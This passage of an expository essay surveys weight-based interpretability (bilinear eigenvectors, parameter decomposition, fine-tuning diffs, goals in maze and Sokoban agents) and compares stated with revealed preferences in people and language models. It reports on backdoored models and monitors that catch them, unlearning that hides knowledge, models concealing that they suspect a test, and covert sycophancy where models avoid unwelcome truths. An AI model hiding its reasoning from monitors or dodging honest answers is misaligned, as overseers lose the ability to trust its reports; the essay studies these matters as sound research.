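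To name the patterns, they used a technique called the J-lens, which averages measurements taken at many positions in a large amount of text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). So even here, they interpreted what was at the far end of a weight by running the model.

A neuron with two unrelated functions at different times would be evidence against Cammarata's claim but not against Shone and Dunlap's, which concerns a single moment. Shone and Dunlap's approach seems more useful for finding goals, because what a neuron promotes is closer to what the model does next. But a neuron that promotes the word "John" doesn't make the model favour John, and neither study identified a neuron or group of neurons that carries a lasting preference. A preference for honesty might depend on thousands of neurons, even if the function of each one is clear. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap usually had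 to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

### Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

Even if every unit had a name, an inspector would still have to work out how each layer combines its inputs. In most networks, each unit applies a rule such as ReLU, so the effect of one input depends on whether the others have switched the unit on. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training networks with bilinear layers, in which each unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. Each output is then a sum of interactions between pairs of inputs, and the strength of each interaction depends only on the weights.

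Suppose a language model has two internal signals. Signal a marks a negation such as "not", and signal b marks that the sentence seems to be leading to a bad word such as "sad". A unit multiplies them, and when the product ab is high, the model predicts a good word instead. The interactions between the two signals form a 2×2 matrix.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | ½ |
| b | ½ | 0 |

Each entry multiplies the signal for its row by the signal for its column, so the total is ½ab + ½ba = ab. The matrix has two eigenvectors, which are directions that it stretches or reverses without otherwise turning them. One is (1, 1), with an eigenvalue of ½, and the other is (1, −1), with an eigenvalue of −½. After scaling both to a length of 1, we can write the output as

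ab = ½((a + b)/√2)² − ½((a − b)/√2)²

If only the negation is present, a is 1 and b is 0. The two terms are then ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If both signals are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. So the unit responds to the combination but not to either signal alone.

A layer with hundreds of inputs works in the same way. Its output in a chosen direction is

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Here x is the list of inputs, and each v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The expression v·x is the sum of the inputs weighted by the entries of v. The formula reproduces the layer's calculation exactly. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, their eigenvectors account for most of what the layer does.

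Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this example in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. Its two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, and those two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the signal they were meant to explain. The researchers acknowledge picking a clear case, but across three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to give a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only times when the feature was active.

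The results for handwritten digits were stronger. With only a handful of eigenvectors per digit, the network's accuracy stayed within about 0.01% of the original, and the most important eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit or the whole digit. In a network trained without precautions against overfitting, some eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the edge of the image. The researchers used these eigenvectors, without running the network, to design a mask that made it misread digits.

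Pearce and colleagues came closest to finding a goal with a puzzle set by Stephen Casper. In the puzzle, a network labels an image "true" if it resembles a secret target picture or that picture's negative, and the solver has to discover the rule. The original solvers needed the training images and a hint, but Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and recovered a recognisable picture of the target from its weights alone. The squares in the formula explain why the network also accepts the negative, since a pattern and its negative give the same result when squared.

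The researchers already knew that the two outputs meant "true" and "false". Interpreting an eigenvector requires knowing what the output means, and in deep networks they had to get this from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activity. Few existing models have bilinear layers. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) describes converting a language model by training it further, but an inspector would then be reading a slightly different network from the one people use. The number of eigenvectors for the first layer also grows exponentially with depth. For a network that is 512 units wide and three layers deep, it would be 512³, or about 134 million.

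### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary networks. It splits the weights into parts that each do a small job, so that any particular input needs only a few of them. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the weights 3 and 1 in its first row and 1 and 3 in its second. With a slash between the rows, one way to split it is

[3 1 / 1 3] = [2 2 / 2 2] + [1 −1 / −1 1]

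If the inputs are 1 and 1, the outputs are 4 and 4, which come entirely from the first part. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the outputs are 2 and −2, which come entirely from the second. This split is better than splitting the matrix into its two rows because it shows that the layer has two separate jobs. If the matrix were split into rows, each of these cases would need both parts.

Each of these parts is a rank-one matrix, so it detects one pattern in the inputs and produces one pattern in the outputs. The first version of the method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, appeared in early 2025. Each of its parts was as large as the whole network, and its developers tested it only on toy models. Later that year, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition needed less computation because it used rank-one parts, and researchers applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. *Interpreting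 Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

In this method, a helper network estimates which parts are necessary for each input, and training reduces how many it marks as necessary. The algorithm then deletes some or all of each unnecessary part, searching for the combination of deletions that does the most damage, and training penalises any change in the model's output. Combinations matter because parts can cancel. If one part adds 5 to a signal and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one shows that the model is using it. There are far too many combinations to try them all. The 2025 version sampled them at random, and searching for the most damaging ones makes the test stricter.

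Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. Many had a recognisable role, such as a pair that together detect "it" followed by a verb like "is". The researchers also changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand, which suggests that they understood at least some of the parts.

The parts still only approximate the original model. With all of them, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the necessary ones, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, about the same as the original's after a tenth of its training. When the search for damaging deletions ran for 20 steps, the text the model wrote still made some sense, but at 160 steps its predictions were nothing like the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every possible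 attack, but it is unclear how much it should survive.

The method could also miss hidden goals. Whatever the parts fail to capture goes into a remainder, which the method treats as unnecessary for every input. If a model had a tendency that appeared only in rare circumstances, the weights behind it might never be needed for ordinary text, and they could end up in this remainder.

### What further training changed

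Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. An inspector with both versions can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to isolate what changed. A popular technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and stores the changes in a small add-on called an adapter.

Spectral methods look for the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most strongly. If fine-tuning had added the matrix [3 1 / 1 3] to a layer's weights, the strongest direction would be (1, 1), which that matrix multiplies by 4, followed by (1, −1), which it multiplies by 2. Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the strongest directions tend to correspond to newly learned behaviours. They built a monitor that raises an alarm when a running model's activity lines up unusually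 closely with one of these directions, and tested it on models with backdoors, which are hidden responses to a secret trigger. The monitor stopped up to 100% of attempts to use the backdoors, with a false alarm rate below 1.2%. The weights alone were enough to find the directions, but the monitor could detect the behaviour only when someone used the trigger.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model, the main reviewer, read a one-page summary of the changes to another model's weights. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 updates that contained a backdoor and none of 80 that didn't. A Gemini 4 model did about as well, while a smaller open model flagged nothing. But when the changes came as LoRA adapters, the main reviewer missed all 48 backdoors. The adapters had changed only the attention layers, and one of the summary's tables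 was empty because it covered only the MLP layers. The same reviewer caught 41 of the 48 when it saw a comparison of the models' outputs instead. A clean result is therefore weak evidence unless the summary covers the weights that changed.

Some methods instead find too many matches. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) examines adapters trained to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The researchers took the strongest directions in each adapter and ranked the words each direction would promote. They searched so many layers and directions that, for every adapter, most of the game's command words came first in at least one ranking. The rankings therefore couldn't distinguish one adapter from another.

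*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns about false discoveries of this kind. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people. The paper points out that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Anyone who claims to have found a goal in a trained network should check whether the same method also finds one in a random network.

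Removing parts of an adapter was more informative. One ALFWorld adapter gave the model both skill at the game and a particular rule to follow. The researchers kept only some of the adapter's changes and had the model play 60 games.

| Changes kept | Games won | Rule followed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 90% |
| MLP layers only | 92% | 92% |
| Attention layers only | 77% | 7% |
| Layers 0–8 only | 48% | 0% |
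| Layers 9–18 only | 83% | 52% |
| Layers 19–27 only | 50% | 48% |

With only the attention changes, the model still won most games but almost never followed the rule, so the rule must depend mainly on the MLP changes. The researchers located the rule by watching how the model played, and its location doesn't show what it was.

Another approach is to train a decoder on many labelled adapters, much as Atkinson did with image-recognition networks. One difficulty is that LoRA stores each change as the product of two matrices, and infinitely many pairs give the same product, just as 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 6. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every pair to a standard form before passing it to the decoder. The decoder can then predict an adapter's attributes and performance without running the model. To predict values this way, researchers would need to train the decoder on adapters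 whose values they already knew, presumably from behaviour.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) create many fine-tuned versions of a model whose changes they know, then use these to train an adapter that makes a model describe how it has changed. With the adapter attached, a new fine-tuned version can report its hidden behaviours and summarise newly learned facts. Although the method starts from a difference in weights, its result is a report that the model gives while running. The main reason to believe this report is that the adapter produced accurate reports for other models.

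Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, and that examining the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into the model. They also tested methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking, most of which seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. If training can hide knowledge, it may also be able to hide a preference, which would leave the model like the agent with the blocked desire Y.

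### Searching small agents for goals

It is hard to say which of a language model's many tendencies should count as goals. The candidates are more obvious in agents trained to play simple games.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) studies a network that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network's channels are grids of activations that correspond roughly to a map of the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the activations in eleven channels tracked its position. They could often send the mouse to a different place by setting a high activation there in one of these channels. Their control was only partial because other parts of the network also carried information about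 where to go.

This experiment shows that the channel affects where the mouse goes, but finding the channel is not enough to show that the mouse wants cheese. A channel that tracked a cat would also affect the mouse's route, because the mouse would avoid the cat's location as represented in the channel. The researchers learned that the cheese channel attracts the mouse by watching the mouse approach the place they had marked. They also had to watch its behaviour to learn that it sometimes prefers the corner to the cheese.

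A later project looked for goals in an agent with about 5 million weights that played Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The researcher first fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations, to predict which goal the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes fitted directly to the information the agent received from the game. If a player with a pickaxe is standing next to coal, it is easy to guess what the player will do next, so the probes' accuracy didn't show that the agent had an internal record of its goal. Adding the probes' patterns to the agent's activations also didn't make it pursue a different goal.

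The researcher had more success with the weights. The researcher trained copies of the agent further with different rewards, such as a reward for killing cows, then grafted some of the retrained weights into the original agent. Grafting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent as good at the new task as the retrained copy.

The grafted weights came from an agent that had already learned to hunt cows, so the experiment shows how little has to change to create that tendency. It does not show that the original agent stored its goals in those weights. The researcher thought the weights probably strengthened reflexes, such as collecting coal whenever it is nearby. Unlike an agent with the goal of getting coal, an agent with only that reflex would not look for coal that was out of sight. The project found no general goal-pursuing mechanism that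 an engineer could redirect to a new target.

Better evidence of such a mechanism comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 1.29 million weights that learned the game from rewards, with no planning procedure built in. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving. In difficult positions, it sometimes paced in circles, which gave it extra time. The researchers could predict its future moves by applying linear probes to its activations, and could change those moves by editing the activations the probes identified. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that a Sokoban network forms plans and that these plans affect its moves.

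Taufeeque and colleagues later traced part of this process to the weights. They found channels that each correspond to a direction. A high activation at a square means that the network's plan includes pushing a box from that square in the channel's direction. The weights between these channels extend a planned route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If the route reaches an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which allows another route to form.

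This is more like a goal than a reflex is, because the network finds a new route to the same target when the first one fails. An inspector who understood these weights could predict what the network would do if someone added a wall. The input includes the positions of the targets, while the weights supply the tendency to plan routes towards whatever squares are marked as targets. But the researchers had to match the channels to the network's moves to find out what the channels meant. Every Sokoban puzzle also has the same aim, so the researchers didn't have to choose between goals that fitted the network's behaviour equally well.

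### From complete explanations to translated activity

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving more practical. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Lewis Smith and others had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

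These decisions reflect what the teams expect to be useful soon, and they don't show that a complete explanation is impossible. Only two months before Lindsey's announcement, Cammarata had argued that the prospects for understanding networks were much better than most researchers thought. Both could be right, since researchers may understand most of a model's neurons long before they can explain how the neurons work together.

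*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for translating a model's activations into text, called a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models. The first writes a description of the activations at one moment, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which favours descriptions that contain what the second model needs. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used this tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output, and they checked these findings with other methods.

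The checks were necessary because training did not directly reward the descriptions for being true, so the two models could in principle learn to pass information through wording that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, however, that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

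Translating a model's activity into a description can reveal what the model is aiming at while it handles a particular input, but the description will omit any preference that the input doesn't bring out. This is a further drawback for finding lasting values, and reading weights does not share it.

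## What people and language models say they prefer and what they choose

Researchers used behaviour to interpret nearly every decoder described so far, so what wiring or weights can show about an agent's values depends partly on how well its choices and statements reveal those values. Economists have compared people's choices with their statements since the early 1970s, and researchers now do the same with language models.

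### What people say they would pay

Economists ask people about their preferences when no market exists to reveal them. For example, a government may run a survey to learn how much people value a cleaner river. The survey can ask for the most each person would pay, ask whether they would pay a given price, or ask for bids in an imaginary auction. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so it is best for bidders to bid what the item is worth to them. If a lamp is worth $20 to Eva and she bids $15, she may lose it to someone who bids $17, when a bid of $20 would have won it for $17. If she bids $25, she may beat a bid of $23 and pay $3 more than the lamp is worth to her.

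Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. When the money is imaginary, people can exaggerate without losing any. Experimenters measure the bias by asking some people a hypothetical question and giving others (or the same people later) a real chance to buy.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, were stricter and included only comparisons whose hypothetical and real payments came from the same method, which left 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio of stated to actual payment was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. A few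 extreme results can produce a gap like this, and the largest ratio in the data was 25.

People exaggerated more about larger sums. In Murphy and colleagues' statistical model, someone who says they would pay $10 will pay about $10, but someone who says $32.50 will pay about half that. The bias was smaller when people chose between options than when they named a figure. Murphy and colleagues also re-examined List and Gallet's data, which had suggested that people exaggerate less about what they would pay for something than about what they would accept to give it up. That result depended on two extreme values from a single study. The finding that people exaggerate less about private goods than about public ones still held.

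Later reviews give different figures for how much people overstate what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* puts the ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay at about 2, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* puts it at 3.2. The reviews cover different goods and average their results in different ways, so there may be no single ratio.

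People who exaggerate how much they would pay for things can still rank them correctly. If Tom doubles every figure, he still gives the highest one to what he wants most. Murphy and colleagues cite a 1996 comparison in which stated values correlated at 0.89 with values estimated from market behaviour. But the order can change if people exaggerate more about public goods than about private ones. Tom might say he would pay $40 for a wetland and $30 for a coat, then actually pay $10 and $25. A survey would then overrate his concern for the common good relative to his concern for himself, a comparison that is especially important when studying values.

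We also can't tell from the size of the bias how it affects experiments that compare two conditions. Suppose people say they would pay $10 more for a coat if well-paid workers made it. Even if we know that they overstate what they would pay for coats in general by 20%, we still don't know how much of the extra $10 they would pay in a shop. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that for this reason the usual measures of hypothetical bias miss the biases that matter in most modern experiments.

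### Preferences that depend on the question

All these ratios treat the real payment as the true value. But people's choices can conflict with one another even when all the money is real. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

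On average, the safe bet is worth $3.86 and the long shot $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported these preference reversals in 1971. In one of their experiments, 127 of 173 people priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Grether and Plott hoped to discredit the finding, but people still reversed their preferences when they were paid according to their answers.

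A trader could exploit someone whose preferences reverse in this way. Suppose Ann prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3.50, but prefers the safe bet when she has to pick one. The trader sells her the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $3.50. Ann agrees to every step and loses $1.50.

A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the biggest prize and adjust too little for the odds, while people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. If so, the question helps to form Ann's preference, and neither of her answers is simply a report of a ranking she already had. But the two bets are worth almost the same, so a small influence is enough to reverse her ranking. Nobody would price a $5 note above a $500 cheque, so reversals are much weaker evidence against settled preferences between options that differ greatly in value.

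Choice blindness raises doubts about the reasons people give for their choices. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give the volunteer the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Volunteers noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

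This also happens with moral opinions. In a study published in 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed some of the statements that people had just rated on a paper survey. When they asked people to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Some may have been inattentive, or too polite to object. But in later experiments with faces, volunteers who had accepted a swap became more likely to choose the face they had first rejected, so falsely reporting a preference can help to create it.

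If a value is a lasting disposition, a preference that exists only because someone asked is not a value, though it may come from one. Ann's dislike of losing money could last for years and affect both her answers, even though the question determines how strongly it affects each one.

### When a statement is better evidence than a choice

Some choices are mistakes. In the 2000 US presidential election, a confusing ballot in Palm Beach County, Florida, led more than 2,000 Democratic voters to vote for Pat Buchanan by accident, according to an analysis by Jonathan Wand and colleagues. Asking these voters which candidate they wanted would have shown their preferences more accurately than their ballots did.

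Inertia can hide a preference too. James Choi and colleagues found in 2002 that out of every 100 employees in their survey, 68 said they were saving too little for retirement. Of those 68, 24 planned to save more within the next few months, and 3 did. Someone who saw only the payroll records might conclude that the other 97 were content. Yet most workers stay in a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically. Keeping the default, whether it is to save or not to save, is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants. The employees' statements may also be exaggerated, since it takes no effort to say that one ought to save.

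Addiction sharpens the conflict between what people say they prefer and what they choose. A smoker who says she wants to quit and then lights a cigarette may be insincere, or she may be unable to act on a sincere wish. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested such wishes in the Philippines by offering smokers a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About 11% signed up. Their smoking and their deposits both reveal preferences, and the deposits support their stated wish to quit. Smokers who were offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who weren't. The 89% who refused didn't necessarily want to keep smoking, because some may have wanted to quit but expected to fail.

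People can choose only among the options they have. If a town has one employer, the fact that everyone works there is weak evidence about who enjoys the work. Similarly, an observer can't learn a thermostat's set point by watching it in a house that never gets cold. An interviewer can ask each worker what they would do if a second employer arrived. The answers may suffer from hypothetical bias, but until a second employer does arrive, they are better evidence than the record of choices.

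### Asking language models

Language models are in some ways easier to survey than people. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times without earlier answers affecting later ones, and can change one word at a time. But a model's statements and actions both consist of text, so it is harder to tell which outputs count as choices with consequences.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome. More capable models stated stronger preferences and contradicted themselves less. This is evidence that their answers follow some order, but the outcomes were hypothetical.

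In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for gaps between the principles models state and the ones they follow. They wrote 23 general questions and several concrete scenarios for each. One question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In the matching scenarios, the model completed a sentence about a nurse or an engineer by choosing "she" or "he". The researchers rephrased each general question ten times to estimate how often the model endorsed the principle. The deviation was the difference between this rate and how often the model followed the principle in the scenarios. A model that endorsed a principle 9 times out of 10 and followed it in half the scenarios would have a deviation of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

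The average deviation was 0.371 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's deviation was 1, the maximum. Small changes to a scenario often changed the model's choice.

Not every deviation is a contradiction, though. In one case, the model answered whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, then had to choose, as Peter, between a richer woman and a more attractive one. A model could consistently think that most people care more about looks and that Peter would prefer the money. In another case, the model answered whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then had to decide whether a car should swerve and hit two people to save five. Someone could accept the first sacrifice and reject the second without changing their principles.

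In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that Gu and colleagues did not measure revealed preferences, because their scenarios were also hypothetical. A model that reads about a runaway car has no reason to treat the situation as real. By economists' definition, Gu and colleagues compared two kinds of stated preference, one general and one specific.

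### Making models do what they choose

Wang and colleagues tried to give models' choices consequences. They tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They offered each model two tasks at a time. The model named its choice on the first line of its answer and then had to do that task.

In one experiment, models chose between two amounts of the same kind of work, one twice as long as the other. Three kinds of work were tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and alphabetizing words), and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. Even a model that likes a task might prefer less of it, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that needed answers of similar length. Suppose a model picks the shorter option in 80% of alphabetizing trials but only 50% of crossword trials.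 Its tedium aversion would be roughly the difference, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Most models were more likely to choose the shorter option when the work was tedious, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general measure of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do. The weaker correlation could more easily be due to chance.

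Dislike of tedium is only one possible reason for these choices. A temperature conversion has one right answer, so a longer list gives the model more chances to make a mistake, whereas a metaphor can hardly be wrong. A model that cared about accuracy but not tedium might make the same choices. An experimenter could separate these explanations with tasks that are tedious but hard to get wrong, such as copying out a single word hundreds of times.

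For another experiment, Wang and colleagues took 180 real questions from the website Quora and had models choose which of two to answer. They scored the results on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. If one option scores d points more than another, the chance of a model choosing it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The most and least popular types of question were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would pick the more popular one about 97% of the time. Models preferred explaining concepts and solving technical problems to recommending products and making ethical judgements.

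The researchers then estimated the effect of each of 15 features of the questions, holding the others constant. A high chance that the asker would not welcome an honest answer lowered a question's score by 310 points. If two questions were otherwise alike, a model would therefore choose the one without this feature about 86% of the time. Obscene questions lost 463 points, and questions where a good answer could help a lot gained 204.

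Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy. They suggest that training against open flattery may have left models with a subtler tendency to avoid saying what people don't want to hear. This is plausible, but the models in the experiment could always choose another question. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model would distort the truth slightly when a user asks only the awkward question. That situation is more common, and distorting the truth is a more harmful kind of sycophancy than avoiding the question. The models themselves also labelled the questions' features, and their labels agreed only moderately.

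Models had an even stronger liking for what the researchers call leisure. The researchers first let the models write freely, then used a language model to compose 20 questions that would lead to similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these to every type of question among the 180 that people had written. But the models also preferred well-written questions, so polished prose may explain some of the attraction. The researchers conclude that many of the preferences were unintended, because developers have no obvious reason to train a model to avoid tedious work. They acknowledge that they could not test this without access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

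Different models had similar preferences. When the researchers ranked the types of question for each model, the median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79. Random choices would not have produced this agreement. The agreement was weaker, at around 0.5 to 0.6, in a third experiment with professional tasks from different industries, where models generally preferred scientific and technical work to real estate. The researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens to save money, but the models were not told about this limit before they chose.

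Nobody knows whether a model has a stake in which task it chooses. A person who chooses a dull job has to sit through it, but a model may have nothing to lose by sorting 160 words. Wang and colleagues avoid this question by using "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose, which is enough for their experiments. In their design, the model's choice always changes what it does next, so these choices are better evidence about behaviour than answers about kayaks.

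### Letting a model decline to choose

The experiments so far forced the model to pick one option, as do most surveys of this kind. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when 24 models are free to decline to choose. To find the models' stated preferences, they asked which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more. They then presented 3,000 written dilemmas in which the possible actions served different values. Each task produced a ranking of 16 values. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were in the same order, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

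When models had to choose both in abstract comparisons of values and in dilemmas, the correlation between the two sets of answers varied widely from model to model. Mahajan and colleagues then allowed the models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and left these answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose for most models, and for Llama 3.1 405B it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A forced answer can conceal a near tie, so removing the near ties left comparisons in which the model had a clearer preference.

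But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This is partly because neutral answers leave less data for ranking the values. If a model gives neutral answers to 2,950 of the 3,000 dilemmas, and each of the remaining 50 sets one value against another, each of the 16 values appears only about six times on average, which is too few for a reliable ranking. The researchers had to exclude models that gave neutral answers more than 99% of the time.

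A near-zero correlation in this setting therefore shows that a forced choice can make a model look more decided than it is, not that what models say is unrelated to what they do. A model that answers neutrally might have no preference between privacy and truthfulness, or it might have learned in training to avoid taking sides. Asking the model what its answer depends on, then supplying that detail, would help distinguish a conditional preference from a habit of evasion.

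Whether a forced-choice test is more informative than one that allows the answer "depends" varies with what the observer wants to predict. A model handling someone's e-mail has to send a message or leave it unsent, so it can't always reply "depends", and a forced choice is closer to this situation. But the model could often ask its user what to do, and a test with only two options would not show whether it tends to do so.

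The dilemmas have the same weakness that Wang and colleagues found in Gu's scenarios, since the model only describes what it would do. Even so, when Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas, its answers rarely matched the ranking better and often matched it worse. Claude models consistently did worse. A ranking may be too crude a guide, since someone can value truthfulness above kindness in general and still think that a small lie is better than a great cruelty.

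### Position bias and the stability of preferences

Models often favour an option because of where it appears in the question. Suppose a model is asked to choose between writing a poem and writing a report, and it chooses the poem 90% of the time when the poem is option A but only 40% when it is option B. An experimenter who always listed the poem first would overestimate how much the model prefers the poem.

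Using both orders separates the two effects. The odds of choosing the poem are 9 to 1 when it comes first and 2 to 3 when it comes second. The square root of their product is √(9 × 2/3), or about 2.4 to 1, so without the effect of position the model would choose the poem about 71% of the time. Wang and colleagues used a statistical model based on the same idea to correct their Elo scores and found large position biases in several models.

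Position bias also affects measures of coherence. A model's preferences are incoherent if they form a circle, for example if it prefers sorting to converting, converting to writing clues, and writing clues to sorting. If the order of the options is random each time, a model that always picks the first one will form a circle in a quarter of all sets of three. Wang and colleagues did not correct for position when they counted circles. Across all 20 models, more capable ones formed fewer circles on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, fell to −0.43, which could be due to chance. In the professional tasks, the correlation without the biased models was only −0.25.

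The researchers still prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe how models behave. But it exaggerates how much more orderly preferences become with capability, because part of the improvement comes from models learning to ignore the letters A and B. The model that writes poems might have perfectly orderly preferences underneath its bias.

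Other evidence on whether models have stable preferences is mixed. Gu and colleagues found that models' answers sometimes change with the wording, and they can also change with the situation. When Wang and colleagues let models write about anything, 84% of the essays were contemplative, with memory and attention among the favourite subjects. When the same models had access to a computer and the internet, they had different interests. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made pictures of mathematical patterns. A person who strongly wants something will usually make some effort to get it, but a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman, mentioned by Wang and colleagues, found that using models' preferences as incentives did not reliably make them work harder.

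However, all the models shared strong preferences between obscene and ordinary questions, even after the correction for position. People's choices also change most easily when two options are close, as the bets showed. Models therefore probably have stable dispositions towards some broad kinds of task, but no settled order among many of the abstract values that researchers ask them to rank. Their reports are still of some use, since models can describe some preferences that researchers have trained into them. An observer can test a particular preference by changing the order, wording and setting, and checking whether the choice stays the same.

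### Models that suspect a test

Good behaviour is weaker evidence of an agent's values if the agent suspects that someone is watching, as language models increasingly do. In one pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

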